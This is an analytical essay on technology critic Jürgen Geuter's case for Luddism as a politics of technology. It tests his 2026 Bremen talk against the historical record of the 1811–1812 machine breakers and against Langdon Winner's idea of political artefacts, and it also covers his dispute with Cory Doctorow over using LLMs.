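# Jürgen Geuter's case for Luddism as a politics of technology

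## Jürgen Geuter and the Luddite label

Jürgen Geuter, who publishes as tante, is a Berlin-based technology critic who calls himself a Luddite. The original Luddites were English textile workers who destroyed machines, mainly in 1811 and 1812, in the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. Geuter uses the word for someone who judges a technology by whom it serves and resists it where it takes power from workers, rather than in today's usual sense of someone hostile to technology. He argues that the machine breakers, understood this way, were right, and that their criticism applies to the AI systems now entering offices. He makes his case most fully in a 2026 talk, *Die Ludditen hatten recht* ("The Luddites were right"). The Arbeitnehmerkammer Bremen, a statutory body representing employees, has published the slides and speaker notes.

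Geuter works with new technology as research director of ART+COM Studios, a Berlin firm that designs interactive installations for physical spaces. He describes the job as looking at new and old technologies to see whether one can do something interesting with them. According to Elevate's *Jürgen Geuter / tante* (2024), a biography for an Austrian festival, he has a diploma in computer science with a minor in philosophy and no longer has any tie to academia. He writes for German and international publications, including Der Spiegel, Die Zeit and Vice. Silbersalz Festival's *Jürgen Geuter* also lists him as an adviser to NGOs, political parties and the German parliament.

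The label came fairly late. An earlier biography from the same Austrian festival, Elevate's *tante*, describes him as a "technical de-evangelist". In the software industry, an evangelist's job is to win enthusiasm for a product, so a de-evangelist presumably does the reverse. By March 2024 the festival was calling him a "de-evangelist and luddite". At about that time Geuter's Mastodon profile read "Communist. Feminist. Antifascist. Luddite.", and he was setting up a mailing list for Luddite events in Berlin. Asked about the combination in an interview, Carter's *Your life is larger than an LLM*, he named conviviality as the value that connects feminism, antifascism and Luddism. He said Luddism contributes a way to describe how technology can destroy livelihoods and the social fabric.

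### The insult, and a technologist who adopts it

The media scholar Gavin Mueller, in the abstract of a lecture, Universität Siegen's *Luddite Futures* (2025), describes "Luddite" as a pejorative for someone who opposes new technology and, by extension, the future it is supposed to bring. The entrepreneur and engineer Marc Tarpenning uses the label good-humouredly in *Anti-Luddism*. He compares new technology to a genie that nobody can put back in the bottle, notes that the machines and progress won, and finds "luddish tendencies" in people of all ages. His own example starts with the answering machine he bought as a student in the early 1980s.

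When "Luddite" is used for people who struggle with answering machines rather than for mill workers, a dispute over wages and control becomes a matter of temperament, and nobody has to answer the objection. Someone who objects to a particular system in a particular workplace is treated as a person who is bad with novelty and will lose anyway.

Some programmers disliked the comparison for just this reason. Simon Willison had avoided it in discussions of AI because he thought it an "offensive, unproductive cheap shot". After reading a magazine article on the Luddites, he wrote in *Rethinking the Luddites in the Age of A.I.* (Willison, 2023) that the comparison was more relevant, and more sympathetic, than he had realised. He was struck by a remark about lace frames, which let one employee do the work of many without the skill the work had usually required.

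When Geuter, a computer scientist, calls himself a Luddite, listeners cannot dismiss him as someone who does not understand technology, so they have to ask what he objects to. This helps him rhetorically, but it is not evidence that he is right, since a degree in computing gives nobody special authority on wages or the history of textiles. The label also has a drawback, because he has to spend the opening of a talk explaining what he does not mean by it.

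His writing supports the claim that he is no technophobe. On Mastodon he defended Fairphone, a maker of longer-lasting phones, against purists who resented that it ships Google's apps, because people need those apps in daily life. He shows this more fully in *KI: Die Innovation, die gar keine ist?* ("AI: the innovation that isn't?"; Geuter, 2024), an essay in the German social science journal PROKLA. Its author's note calls him a computer scientist, author and Luddite. In the essay he credits AI with real advances in machine translation, recognising objects in pictures and some steps of medical diagnosis, though he doubts that professional translators feel enriched.

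In the essay, Geuter criticises what he calls empty innovation. He distinguishes an invention, such as the assembly line, from the innovation, which in that case was the change it made in how people organised work and who held power there. Innovation becomes empty when organisations adopt a fashionable invention at about the same time, see no measurable improvement, and justify adopting it by calling it innovative. He thinks this happened with blockchains and "agile" management. In care homes, bad working conditions drive staff away, and ministries respond by paying for AI experiments, although a chatbot cannot wash or feed anyone. The argument does not mention Luddites, but Geuter repeatedly asks whose problem a given machine solves, and he later asks the same question in the Luddites' name.

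He had been asking versions of this question elsewhere. In a Vienna talk, *Glaubt nicht alles, was ihr glaubt* (2025) ("Don't believe everything you believe"), he applied it to the ideals of his own milieu, such as open licences, transparency and decentralisation. On one slide he asks who benefits most from them. On another he writes, in translation, that transparency without power is bullshit.

### The Bremen talk

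Membership in the Arbeitnehmerkammer, or chamber of employees, is automatic, unlike membership in a trade union. Arbeitnehmerkammer Bremen's *Leistungsbilanz 2025*, its annual report, explains that Bremen's parliament set up the chamber more than a century ago as a body under public law. Everyone employed in Bremen or Bremerhaven belongs to it and pays 0.11 percent of gross wages, the rate since January 2026. Its legal duties include advising parliament and government in its members' interest.

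The chamber's event in January 2026 was about AI and the future of work, and its subtitle referred to shaping shifts of power. The chamber represents local employees, and more than a fifth of the 3,337 it surveyed already worked with AI (*KammerKompakt Digitalisierung*, 2025). Another speaker, Detlef Gerst of the metalworkers' union IG Metall, reported that 45 percent of works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees inside a company, had no part in their employers' transformation projects. Richter (2026), in *Upskilling oder Deskilling*, asked whether AI makes its users more competent or more dependent. Geuter therefore did not have to persuade the organisers that AI at work raises questions of power. He added a history of those questions and a harsher verdict on the technology.

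Geuter's slides come with terse notes rather than a transcript, so he may have said more in the room or put things more carefully. The notes are also somewhat older than the event. He links to a news story of 21 August 2025 and writes that ChatGPT has been on the market for almost three years, which suggests he wrote them before the end of November 2025. His evidence on AI therefore dates from about autumn 2025 at the latest, unless he added to it aloud.

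Geuter starts with two pictures of the Luddites that his listeners may have. One likens them to the Amish, American religious communities who, as he describes them, refuse much modern technology because they consider hard work a moral good. The other, from teaching material for schools, shows the Luddites as wanting to stop progress. The Amish comparison turns the Luddites' objection into a creed, but on his account the textile workers were defending their time, their income and their say over the work, all of which people can bargain about. The school version treats progress as one thing, so that resisting any machine means resisting all progress. Geuter responds with a slide that reads, in translation, "Progress for whom?"

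The Bremen notes describe an industry in which industrialists had the money and the raw materials, but skilled workers ran production. The workers largely divided up their own time, improved their own tools, and kept much of what the improvements gained, which Geuter calls an innovation dividend. The way the machine owners wanted to use machines threatened that arrangement, and the Luddites broke machines to fight that use. Geuter presents Taylorism as the opposite of the weavers' autonomy. This management doctrine, from about 1900, splits work into small prescribed steps and moves knowledge of the whole from workers to managers.

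Geuter argues that the new looms' efficiency gains took a long time to arrive, in answer to the objection that owners were bound to want more efficient machines. The gains came only after owners had rebuilt the whole process around the looms, and they came with pollution, lower wages and worse cloth. He sees the same delay with computers, and quotes the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. He also cites John Maynard Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour working week. Geuter's notes give 2023 as the year it was due, but Keynes was writing in 1930 about life a hundred years later. Geuter then contrasts OpenAI's and Anthropic's forecasts for AI with studies, most of them from 2025, that found little or no benefit at work.

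Geuter thinks AI can harm workers even if it does so little. An employer can cut jobs "because of AI" as long as people believe AI can do them, whether or not it can. The employer can also tell anyone who asks for more pay that the company will use AI instead. The payments company Klarna had to hire people again after its cuts, and Geuter asks whether the new staff earn as much as the old staff did and whether they feel secure in their jobs.

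He then argues that employers grow dependent on Microsoft, Google and Amazon while their own organisations lose the knowledge of how to do the work. His example is the office software Microsoft 365, which in his view gets more expensive every year without improving. He concludes from all this that AI is a political artefact, a thing whose design or purpose favours one distribution of power, whoever uses it. He takes that idea from the researcher Ali Alkhatib.

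Geuter ends with economic arguments. He writes that Nvidia, a chip maker, is the only company selling AI that earns a profit, and that a country of skilled workers like Germany has nothing to gain from making ever cheaper and worse goods. He also makes a practical argument that might appeal to employers: giving employees room to solve problems in their own way lets a firm change its procedures quickly. A team meeting may be enough, whereas changing an automated process would require a supplier and cost hundreds of thousands of euros.

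Geuter concludes that the Luddites' criticism was accurate and holds just as well today, and that "we" may have to try again where they failed.

Geuter's case depends less on AI being useless than one might expect. If the systems do become productive, the employer's threat becomes more believable, so the argument about power still holds and may even get stronger. The appeal to employers is harder to sustain, because it assumes that AI costs them money and reduces quality and knowledge. Geuter still makes that appeal. His interview with the economics magazine Surplus, *KI bedeutet am Ende mehr Arbeit* ("AI means more work in the end"; Geuter, 2026), is about how companies can stand up to the hype.

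The word "right" is also ambiguous. In his notes, Geuter endorses the Luddites' criticism, which one can do without endorsing machine-breaking. Yet the closing slide includes a statement that some machines must be broken, and he leaves open in the notes what that would mean for software running in somebody else's data centre.

### The company he keeps

Geuter is one of several writers who have taken up the word "Luddite" again, and his talk borrows openly from two of them. The older is David Noble, a historian of technology, who argues in *Progress Without People* (1993) that two habits of thought keep people from seeing the technology of the present. One is technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. The other is faith in progress, which subordinates today's decisions to a promised future. In the passage Geuter quotes, Noble writes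 that the Luddites were perhaps the last people in the West to see technology "in the present tense" and to act on what they saw. Geuter draws on this to reply to the school material, arguing that the question is what a machine does now and to whom.

Geuter takes from Mueller's *Breaking Things at Work* (2021) the claim that the Luddite revolt was aimed at industrial society, not at machines as such. His slide draws a comparison with a boxer, who does not fight against fists. The title of his talk is also close to the book's subtitle, *The Luddites Were Right About Why You Hate Your Job*. According to Festivaletteratura's *Luddites of the world, unite!* (2022), Mueller similarly told an Italian audience that the machine breaking was part of a social movement that had thought about what automation threatened in its trade and community.

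The journalist Brian Merchant brought the story to a wider public with *Blood in the Machine* (2023). The blog post *The Neo-Luddite Movement* summarises the book as the history of a labour movement against capitalism, with comparisons to present-day movements. Merchant has since interviewed hundreds of workers whose jobs AI has disrupted. The summary of the podcast *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026) gives his view that bosses are using the new technology as leverage to deskill and destabilise workers. Geuter argued much the same in Bremen, where his last slide had a line, probably Merchant's, to the effect that bosses, not robots, are taking people's jobs.

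Jathan Sadowski, a lecturer in information technology at Monash University in Australia, is not mentioned in the notes. His book *The Mechanic and the Luddite* (2025) examines both how technology works and whom it works for under capitalism. He discussed it on Paris Marx's podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, in an episode The Nation published as *How to See Tech Like a Luddite* (2025). Geuter had been Marx's guest the year before, for a live session at the Berlin conference re:publica. The programme for that session, *"Tech won't save us" live*, described the podcast as inspired by the Luddites. The three evidently know one another's work.

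By October 2025 the label had spread well beyond that circle. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025), a commentary from a Washington think tank whose donors include Google and Microsoft, calls for rehabilitating the Luddites as people who refused to let business owners dictate the terms of technological change. It asks for rules on where employers may monitor workers and where AI may replace human decisions. Geuter could agree with most of that, but he would reject the commentary's description of AI as "infinitely more capable" than earlier machines across a far wider range of tasks.

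Luddism in the Brookings sense is a complaint about who decides, so a Luddite can still believe every claim the industry makes about what its technology can do. Geuter's version adds the criticism of empty innovation from his earlier essays, and he presents AI as both a threat to workers and a bad purchase for their employers. He also brings in the German worry about dependence on American suppliers, and he speaks as someone whose day job is trying out new technology.

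Nathan Schneider shares the politics, but in *What comes after Luddism?* he questions how far resistance to the big technology companies should centre on Luddite lore. The worry is a fair one to raise about Geuter's argument, since he asks an audience of German employees in 2026 to recognise themselves in English weavers and knitters of 1812.

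## What the historical record says about the Luddites

In the notes that Arbeitnehmerkammer Bremen published, Geuter begins his history in the eighteenth century, when England had the world's largest textile industry. He says textile workers were independent because only they, often organised in guilds or something similar, knew how to make the cloth. The power loom, a weaving machine driven by water or steam, threatened that independence. On Geuter's account, workers organised in cells destroyed hundreds of mechanical looms in 1811 and 1812, and the state responded with the death penalty. He adds that their supposed leader, General Ludd, did not exist, so nobody could catch him.

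Geuter relies on Gavin Mueller to interpret the revolt. Mueller uses a comparison with a boxer to present machines as the chief weapon of an industrial society that threatened the workers' way of life. Geuter adds that Mueller even considers the Luddites Marxists before there were any. Loeb explains Mueller's reasoning in *Specters of Ludd*, a review of his book, saying that by acting together, with their communities' support, the Luddites came to see themselves as workers whose interests opposed those of their employers.

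Historians largely agree with Geuter that the Luddites were not technophobes. Binfield (2004) says so plainly in *Writings of the Luddites*, an edition of their letters, songs and proclamations. But he also objects to taking the word "Luddism" out of its historical setting, whether as an insult or as a rallying cry, because the conditions of the time were so particular. Those conditions also differed a good deal between the three regions where Luddites were active.

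### Three trades and their machines

The Luddites of Nottinghamshire and the neighbouring counties were framework knitters, who made stockings on a hand-operated knitting machine that was already about two centuries old. Piece rates were falling along with demand, and people from outside the trade had bought frames to rent out, which brought in more workers. Hosiers, the merchants who ran the trade, were also using wide frames to produce flat cloth, which was cut out and sewn up at the back to make cheap stockings. Randall (2006), in *'Engines of Mischief'*, notes that knitters had long accepted wide frames for making pantaloons. They wanted the old prices, stockings knitted in one piece, and wages in money instead of goods. On 11 March 1811, after a demonstration in Nottingham, a crowd broke about fifty frames in the village of Arnold.

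In Yorkshire the most active Luddites were croppers, who finished woollen cloth by cutting its raised surface smooth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds. The gig mill raised the surface by machine, and the shearing frame did the cutting. In 1809 Parliament had repealed the old laws that regulated the trade, and the croppers wanted the machines gone. From February 1812 they attacked small workshops, and by early April most of the small masters had taken their frames down or seen them smashed. The large mills were harder to attack. At Rawfolds on 12 April the owner, William Cartwright, and a guard of soldiers fired on the attackers and fatally wounded two. Later that month men shot and killed another mill owner, William Horsfall.

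In Lancashire and Cheshire, the Luddites attacked power looms. Cotton weavers who worked at home could see that the looms would end their trade, and they had failed to persuade manufacturers to limit their use. The attacks there overlapped with food riots and radical politics. A crowd of about 3,000 besieged a mill at Middleton, and on 24 April rioters burned down another at Westhoughton, which held about 170 steam looms.

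Geuter's account combines details from these regions. His power looms come from Lancashire, but General Ludd and the small disguised parties come from the Midlands. The crowds of thousands who attacked mills in daylight can hardly be called cells. He is right about the leader. In *The search for 'General Ludd'*, Navickas (2005) traces the name to a Leicestershire expression for a machine breaker. She also quotes an army captain who hunted Luddites and concluded that the most daring man in each district took the title.

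Geuter also leaves out much of what made those years so bad. The war with Napoleon and the trade blockades had closed export markets, and food was expensive after two poor harvests. Binfield thinks machines were the easiest threat for textile workers to attack, but not the main one.

### Troops, trials and the 1812 Act

Figures for the damage are rough. Luddites had broken more than 800 frames by 1812, according to *Luddite frame breaking*, a Knitting Together page on the history of the knitting industry. Roberts (2017), in *Rural Luddism and the makeshift economy of the Nottinghamshire framework knitters*, counts incidents because he thinks the evidence is too thin to count the frames broken in each attack. He finds 151 reports from the East Midlands for the two main waves between March 1811 and February 1812, 124 of them from Nottinghamshire.

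The government sent about 1,900 soldiers to Nottingham, which the Home Secretary described as more than any local disturbance had ever required. *The machine breakers* (Hobsbawm, 1952) puts the number of troops across all the regions at 12,000, more than Wellington had taken to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. Randall cites an estimate of 35,000, which includes the local militia. In March 1812 a court in Nottinghamshire sentenced five men to be transported to a penal colony for seven or fourteen years. In January 1813 the authorities hanged seventeen men at York, three of them for Horsfall's murder.

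In the note under his slide on the law of 1812, Geuter wrongly writes that the Crown explicitly made the destruction of power looms punishable by death. The slide itself gives the law's usual short title, which mentions stocking frames. History of Information's *The Ludd Machine-Breaking Riots Occur* contains the same mistake. The Act, dated 20 March 1812, covers machines and tools for making knitted goods and lace, as well as machinery in mills that prepared or spun yarn for those trades. It does not mention power looms or the croppers' shearing frames. Someone who burned down a weaving mill could still be hanged under other laws.

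The error does little to weaken Geuter's claim that the state sided with the owners, but it may have led him to miss a good example. Parliament imposed the death penalty for breaking an old machine that people worked by hand, which fits particularly badly with the school material he criticises, in which the Luddites want to stop progress.

The Act was not much use in court. Nottingham's town clerk, George Coldham, had warned the government that his informers would stop talking if their evidence could get a man hanged. But in Randall's view, the threat of hanging and the extra troops together changed the mood in the Midlands, and frame breaking there largely stopped. The knitters then turned to Parliament and gathered over 10,000 signatures for a bill to regulate their trade. The House of Lords rejected it in July.

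### How independent the workers were

Another part of the Act bears on Geuter's picture of autonomous workers. If Luddites broke a frame in the house of someone who didn't own it, the householder had to tell the owner or a nearby agent within 24 hours and go before a magistrate within 48, or risk a fine and prison. Parliament wanted this rule because few knitters owned the frames they worked on. They rented them by the week and owed the rent whether or not they produced any stockings.

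Randall writes that the knitters liked to see themselves as artisans but struggled to keep any real autonomy. Hobsbawm quotes an 1814 letter in which the town clerk explained that firms acquired "entire control of their workmen" by renting out the machines. Most knitters were also poor. Roberts contrasts them with Joseph Woolley, a knitter who kept a diary and earned close to a pound a week in good times. About two thirds of knitters worked in the coarser branches of the trade, where they earned little more than a third of that.

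Geuter's description fits the croppers much better. They had one of the strongest craft unions outside London, and their employers depended on them because cloth could not be sold unfinished and few men had the skill to finish it.

Geuter's "innovation dividend", the gain that workers kept from improving their own tools, is the hardest part of his case to match to the knitters. A knitter who found a way to work faster would have earned more at a fixed piece rate, but the hosier could cut the rate, and the knitter still owed rent on his frame. He probably didn't keep most of the gain for long. He did have some freedom to set his own pace, because he worked in his own village, often far from the hosier, who had little control over how fast he worked.

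### What the Luddites spared

In November 1811 a hosier in Bulwell, probably Edward Hollingworth, received a letter signed "Ned Lu[d]". The writer told him either to take down his frames or to stop paying in goods and have stockings made in the proper way. On the night of 10 November a group attacked Hollingworth's house. The defenders shot one man dead and drove the others off, but the attackers came back, forced their way in and smashed every wide frame, leaving the ordinary frames alone. They also destroyed the furniture, an act Randall describes as revenge.

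Other employers could protect their property by raising pay. Later that month, some silk hosiers agreed to pay more for black silk stockings, and the workmen published a note thanking the firms by name. Randall takes the note as a signal that the Luddites would leave those firms' property alone.

The attackers chose which frames to break by width, which is good evidence against the idea that Luddites hated machines as such. They were enforcing terms, a practice Hobsbawm calls "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters scattered over dozens of villages could not easily sustain a strike, but breaking a frame ensured that nobody else could work on it. Hobsbawm adds that miners and weavers had used the same method throughout the eighteenth century, and often won.

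This selectivity is weaker evidence that the Luddites welcomed technology on fair terms, because the frames they spared at Hollingworth's were the kind on which they earned their own living. In Yorkshire, a master named James Brook, fearing an attack, had already dismantled the shearing frame he had recently bought. The Luddites smashed it anyway and left all his other shears undamaged. They were also selective, but they singled out the new machine. The boxer comparison therefore works well for Nottinghamshire, where breaking frames was a way to put pressure on their owners. It works less well for the croppers, because the trade would have needed fewer of them even if they had owned the shearing frames themselves.

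Hobsbawm gives an example from a generation earlier that supports Geuter's case better. Between 1778 and 1780, machine breakers in Lancashire spared spinning jennies with up to 24 spindles, which could be used at home, and destroyed the larger ones, which were suitable only for factories. Both kinds were new technology, but they differed in who could own and use them. Hobsbawm warns, however, against reading too much into this example.

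Some of the Luddites' choices fit Geuter's politics badly. By late November 1811, Nottinghamshire Luddites were also breaking frames that hosiers used at reduced rates and, in some cases, frames worked by women. Women and people without a full apprenticeship could operate wide frames with little training, and the knitters objected to both groups. Defending the trade's bargaining power meant keeping others out of it. An answer to Geuter's question, "Progress for whom?", should include the women who lost that work.

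Roberts doubts that the Nottinghamshire movement was as disciplined as historians have portrayed it. Just under a quarter of the incidents he lists were not frame breaking, and half of those were arson. He connects them with an older kind of rural protest and with poverty in the villages, where land enclosure and low poor relief had left knitters with fewer ways to get by.

### Marxists before Marx?

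Historians have long disagreed about how political the Luddites were. E. P. Thompson saw them as a step in the making of a working class, and as a movement that "continually trembled on the edge of ulterior revolutionary objectives". Malcolm Thomis, whose book on them appeared in 1970, found little link to radical politics or plans for an uprising. He saw machine-breaking as a calculated policy for industrial ends. Navickas places Thompson and Thomis at opposite extremes, with John Dinwiddy in between. Dinwiddy found that trade disputes and radical politics became entangled in the northern counties, but not in the Midlands.

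Mueller is closer to Thompson, and he has a fair amount of evidence from Yorkshire and Lancashire. Neither of the two men who died after the attack on Rawfolds worked in the woollen trade. Whole communities kept silent when magistrates offered rewards. This looks like the solidarity Mueller has in mind.

The Nottinghamshire knitters' own statements make it awkward to call them Marxists. They appealed to a royal charter of 1663, which they believed allowed them to destroy frames that made fraudulent goods, and they told the "Gentlemen Hosiers" that they sought only a "reciprocal Advantage" in the trade. They wanted to restore an old bargain with employers. The label is also awkward because Marx himself criticised machine breaking.

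Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), warns against searching this period for forerunners of later causes. But he writes that the Luddites' aspirations "were valid in terms of their own experience", even if their hostility to the new industry was backward-looking, and that lost causes may offer insights into evils that have yet to be cured. Geuter could build on this argument without presenting the Luddites as early Marxists.

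The Luddites also had more success than Geuter's closing call to try again suggests. Hosiers in Nottingham raised their prices more than once, although the agreements did not last. The owners of the mill at Middleton announced that they would stop using their power looms. Hobsbawm thinks that shearmen in Wiltshire delayed mechanisation there by rioting in 1802, and that farm labourers were even more successful in 1830, when they destroyed threshing machines that never came back on the old scale. He also says that these methods could not have stopped industrial capitalism as a whole.

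### The power loom, pay and Taylorism

Geuter is right that power looms took a long time to become profitable. Edmund Cartwright invented one around 1787, but Randall dates the first economically viable version to about 1811, and it could weave only coarse calico. Hobsbawm considers this normal, because the more capital a machine ties up, the later it crosses what he calls the "threshold of profit". But Geuter dates the breakthrough to the middle of the nineteenth century, which is rather late, since Britain went from about 2,400 power looms in 1813 to roughly 100,000 in 1833.

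Geuter is also right that owners had to rebuild the work around the machine. In April 1812 someone signing as "General Justice" gave Thomas Garside, a manufacturer in Stockport, seven days to remove his "Dressing Machines", which strengthened the warp, the lengthwise threads, for use on power looms. So a manufacturer who wanted to weave by steam needed new machines to prepare the warp, a factory, and people willing to work there instead of at home.

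The claim that workers ended up no better off needs qualifying, partly because war and bad harvests lowered living standards in the same years. Thompson reports that economic historians, optimists and pessimists alike, agreed that real wages fell during the Napoleonic Wars. In his view, average material standards rose slightly between 1790 and 1840, in exchange for harder work and less security. Hand-loom weavers were among those who could afford little beyond bare necessities. The economic historian Robert Allen later estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent.

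These figures cover the whole economy, so they cannot isolate the effect of the power loom. They do support Geuter's broader point that output can rise for decades without raising wages much. If anything, his claim understates how badly hand-loom weavers fared. It is too harsh as a judgement on industrialisation in the long run, because real wages rose much faster after the 1840s, though that did little to help people who had been weavers in 1812.

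The best support for Geuter's complaint about worse goods comes from trades other than weaving. Knitters argued against cut-up stockings, and Binfield remarks that shearing frames could not match the quality of hand-cropped cloth.

Geuter suggests that owners bought new machines, despite their doubtful returns, partly to gain power over workers. Hobsbawm argues instead that most owners bought them to avoid being driven out of business by competitors who already had them. Yorkshire's small master dressers fit Hobsbawm's explanation well, since they reluctantly adopted shearing frames when trade was poor. The machines weakened their workers' bargaining power, but the owners need not have planned this.

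Geuter finds such a plan in Taylorism, named after the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor. Managers split up the work, prescribe one best method, fix where and when each task happens, and have someone other than the worker check quality. Geuter argues that trained workers had previously passed on by word of mouth what they knew about how the parts of a job fitted together, so management depended on them. Taylor's system was meant to end that dependence, so Geuter contrasts it with the self-directed work the Luddites had defended.

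The comparison is useful, though the wide frame had a narrower effect than Taylor's system. It let hosiers hire people with less training, which led to deskilling, the loss of skill and of the bargaining power that comes with it. But hosiers still could not dictate how a knitter in a distant village spent the day. Employers needed factories and supervisors, and later Taylor's stopwatch, to gain that control. Workers resisted it too, sometimes more successfully than the Luddites. Loeb points to Mueller's example of a strike at the Watertown Arsenal, an American weapons factory, where Congress took the workers' side. Yet many socialists of the time accepted Taylor's methods as an objective way to raise productivity and improve workers' lives.

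## The argument that technology is political

The socialists who accepted Taylor's methods as objective assumed that one can judge a way of organising work without asking who gains power from it. Geuter rejects that assumption, for machines as well as for management. He has to argue the point separately, because the history of English textile workers does not by itself tell anyone what to think of AI. His Bremen notes jump from slide to slide and never set out the steps, but the argument seems to run like this:

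1. People choose which technologies to build and how to use them. No technology arrives by its own logic.
2. Such choices give some people more time, income or say over their work and leave others with less, so anyone who calls a technology progress has to add for whom.
3. Neither novelty nor openness settles who gains.
4. Some technologies favour one distribution of power, whoever uses them.
5. AI is such a technology, because it moves power from workers and organisations to a few large companies.
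6. The people who lose by it therefore have reason to resist AI itself, and not only particular uses of it.

Geuter's critics on the left accept most of what this list says about technology in general. They disagree with him about AI.

### Progress, novelty and openness

Geuter starts the argument with Noble's criticism of determinism and faith in progress. On a slide that Arbeitnehmerkammer Bremen published, Noble calls determinism "the domination of the present by the past" and faith in progress the domination of the present by the future. Someone who holds either belief has little reason to ask what a machine is doing to people now.

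Climate policy is the best example of faith in progress in the PROKLA essay. Geuter cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who said in October 2024 that the world would miss its climate goals anyway and should bet on AI to solve the problem. People have known for decades that they need to rebuild the energy system and use less energy. Geuter thinks the promise of AI lets them put this off, and he calls it a completely empty innovation with serious effects. He overstates one piece of evidence when he writes that Microsoft gave up its 2030 climate target, since the headline of the Bloomberg report he cites says only that AI "imperils" the goal.

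Geuter makes a similar argument about openness in the Vienna slides, which he presented under the name tante. He writes on one slide, in translation, "Means are not ends", and on the next that many of his audience's means do not necessarily contain the values they want. An open licence, for example, lets anybody use a piece of software, including the companies with the most money to build on it. Decentralised networks have no central owner, but in his words "the price is Nazis", presumably because nobody can shut them out of the whole network. He then shows the title of an essay by the American political theorist Langdon Winner.

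### Winner's two kinds of political artefact

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) defines politics as arrangements of power and authority among people. He describes two ways an artifact can be political.

In the first, someone settles a dispute by designing or installing a machine. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II, whose Chicago factory made harvesting machines, was fighting the iron moulders' union. To "weed out the bad element among the men", he spent about $500,000 on largely untested moulding machines that unskilled workers could run. They made worse castings at a higher cost, and the factory abandoned them after three years, but by then the union was gone. Geuter makes a very similar argument about AI, that a machine that does a job badly can still weaken the people who used to do it.

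A technology can have political effects that nobody intended. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvested tomatoes in a single pass and saved growers five to seven dollars a ton. It cost more than $50,000, so it made sense only on large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner has never heard anyone call this a plot. He blames decades of agricultural research that favoured big companies, and he adds that people who object to such machines end up looking "antitechnology", a problem the Luddites share.

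In these cases people could have built or used the machines differently. Winner takes another example from Noble, who studied two ways of automating machine tools. One recorded a skilled machinist's movements and played them back, while the other followed instructions that programmers wrote away from the shop floor. The components were much alike, but the choice between them affected how much power the machinists kept. Winner thinks people have the most freedom to choose when a technology is new, before investment and habit make it hard to change. If so, the best time to argue about AI in offices is while employers are still introducing it.

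Winner's second kind of political artefact leaves no such choice, because adopting the technology means adopting a form of authority with it. His clearest example is the atom bomb, which needs a strict chain of command under any government. In a weaker version of the claim, a technology is only "strongly compatible" with a certain order. Advocates of solar power, for instance, say that it suits local control but does not guarantee it. In 1872, Friedrich Engels made the strong claim about cotton mills. He argued that the steam engine fixed the timing of the work, so workers would have to submit to authority even after a revolution had made the mill their own.

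Nordmann's *Epistemological Luddism* (2021) explains that Winner wants people to unplug a system for a while and learn from its absence, rather than wreck machines. Winner had his students spend a week without a technology they depended on and write down what happened. An office could similarly test Geuter's claim about lost knowledge by switching off its AI tools for a month and seeing which tasks the staff could still do.

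### AI as a project

Geuter uses Alkhatib's definition to move from artefacts in general to AI. In the wording that A Working Library quotes, AI is "an ideological project to shift authority and autonomy away from individuals" and towards centralised structures of power. Geuter's German version adds organisations to those losing power and replaces the centralised structures with central monopolies. The first change matters because Geuter wants to persuade employers that they are among the losers. Geuter concludes that AI is a political artefact rather than a "technical artefact with political consequences" (in translation).

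The term "AI" is unusually loose, which makes it less odd to define the technology as a project. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. Geuter had made a related distinction in PROKLA between statistical systems that extract patterns from data and the AI of the media, to which people ascribe almost human abilities. If the same word covers a translation tool and a forecast of superhuman machines, the main thing the two have in common may be the plans of the people selling them.

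The definition creates a difficulty, though, because Winner writes about things, such as a moulding machine or a reactor, whereas a project consists of people pursuing an aim. If AI is by definition a project to centralise power, then it is undeniably political, but we still have to find out whether a particular program belongs to the project. An article in Stanford Social Innovation Review claims only that AI "as it's currently developed and deployed" is less a technical system than an ideological project, which is easier to defend than Geuter's version. It also implies that people could develop and deploy AI differently, in which case AI would not favour the same side regardless of who used it.

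### The machine and its use

Geuter defends the Luddites because they opposed the way industrialists wanted to use machines, and his notes emphasize those words. Later in the same talk he condemns AI for what it is, which does not follow from his defence of the Luddites. If anything, someone who judges machines by their use should be willing to accept a large language model (LLM) that workers control. To condemn the model itself, Geuter needs further premises about how companies make LLMs and who owns them. He supplied some of these in February 2026 in a dispute with Cory Doctorow, the science fiction writer and digital rights activist.

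In *Six years of Pluralistic*, published on 19 February for his blog's sixth anniversary, Doctorow (2026) explained that he checks each post for typos with an LLM that he runs on his own laptop using Ollama. It finds three or four a day, and about half of the errors it reports are not errors. He expected complaints, and answered them in advance by calling the refusal of LLMs because of their origins "purity culture". By that reasoning, he wrote, people would also have to give up computer chips, because William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, was a racist. He thought it better to seize a technology and make free and open versions of it. He also wrote that there is nothing unethical about scraping the web to build datasets, since search engines do it too.

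Geuter replied within days in an essay, *Acting ethically in an imperfect world*. This account of his argument relies on two bloggers' responses to it. Martin Hähnel's *A Critique Of A Critique (Of LLMs And Technology Critique In General)* quotes several passages, and Hong Minhee's *Acting materialistically in an imperfect world* summarises the argument. According to Hong, Geuter called Doctorow's purists a straw man. He said critics object to the electricity and water that LLMs consume, training data collected without consent, exploitative data labelling in the Global South, and damage to shared knowledge such as open source software. He also argued that building a rival to the largest models would cost billions and do the same environmental harm.

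These premises can support the argument where the Luddites' example cannot, because they concern the model before anyone uses it. But not all of them show that an LLM is political in Winner's stronger sense. A developer could ask for consent, pay the labellers properly and still produce an LLM. The cost of training is a better argument, because it favours companies with a lot of capital, much as the tomato harvester favoured large farms. One could therefore call the largest models strongly compatible with concentrated ownership. But once a smaller model has been trained and released, other people can run it on a laptop. Winner allows for systems like this, in which some parts are flexible and others are not.

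Geuter seems to accept part of this. In a passage Hähnel quotes, he says that many criticisms of LLMs "probably wouldn't even apply that strongly" to Doctorow's typo checking. He also drafts a defence he would have respected, in which Doctorow acknowledges the criticisms, says that the tool is the best way to do his work for now, and points out that he uses a small open model and checks the results. So Geuter can accept some uses of an LLM, even though in Bremen he called AI a political artefact without making any such exception.

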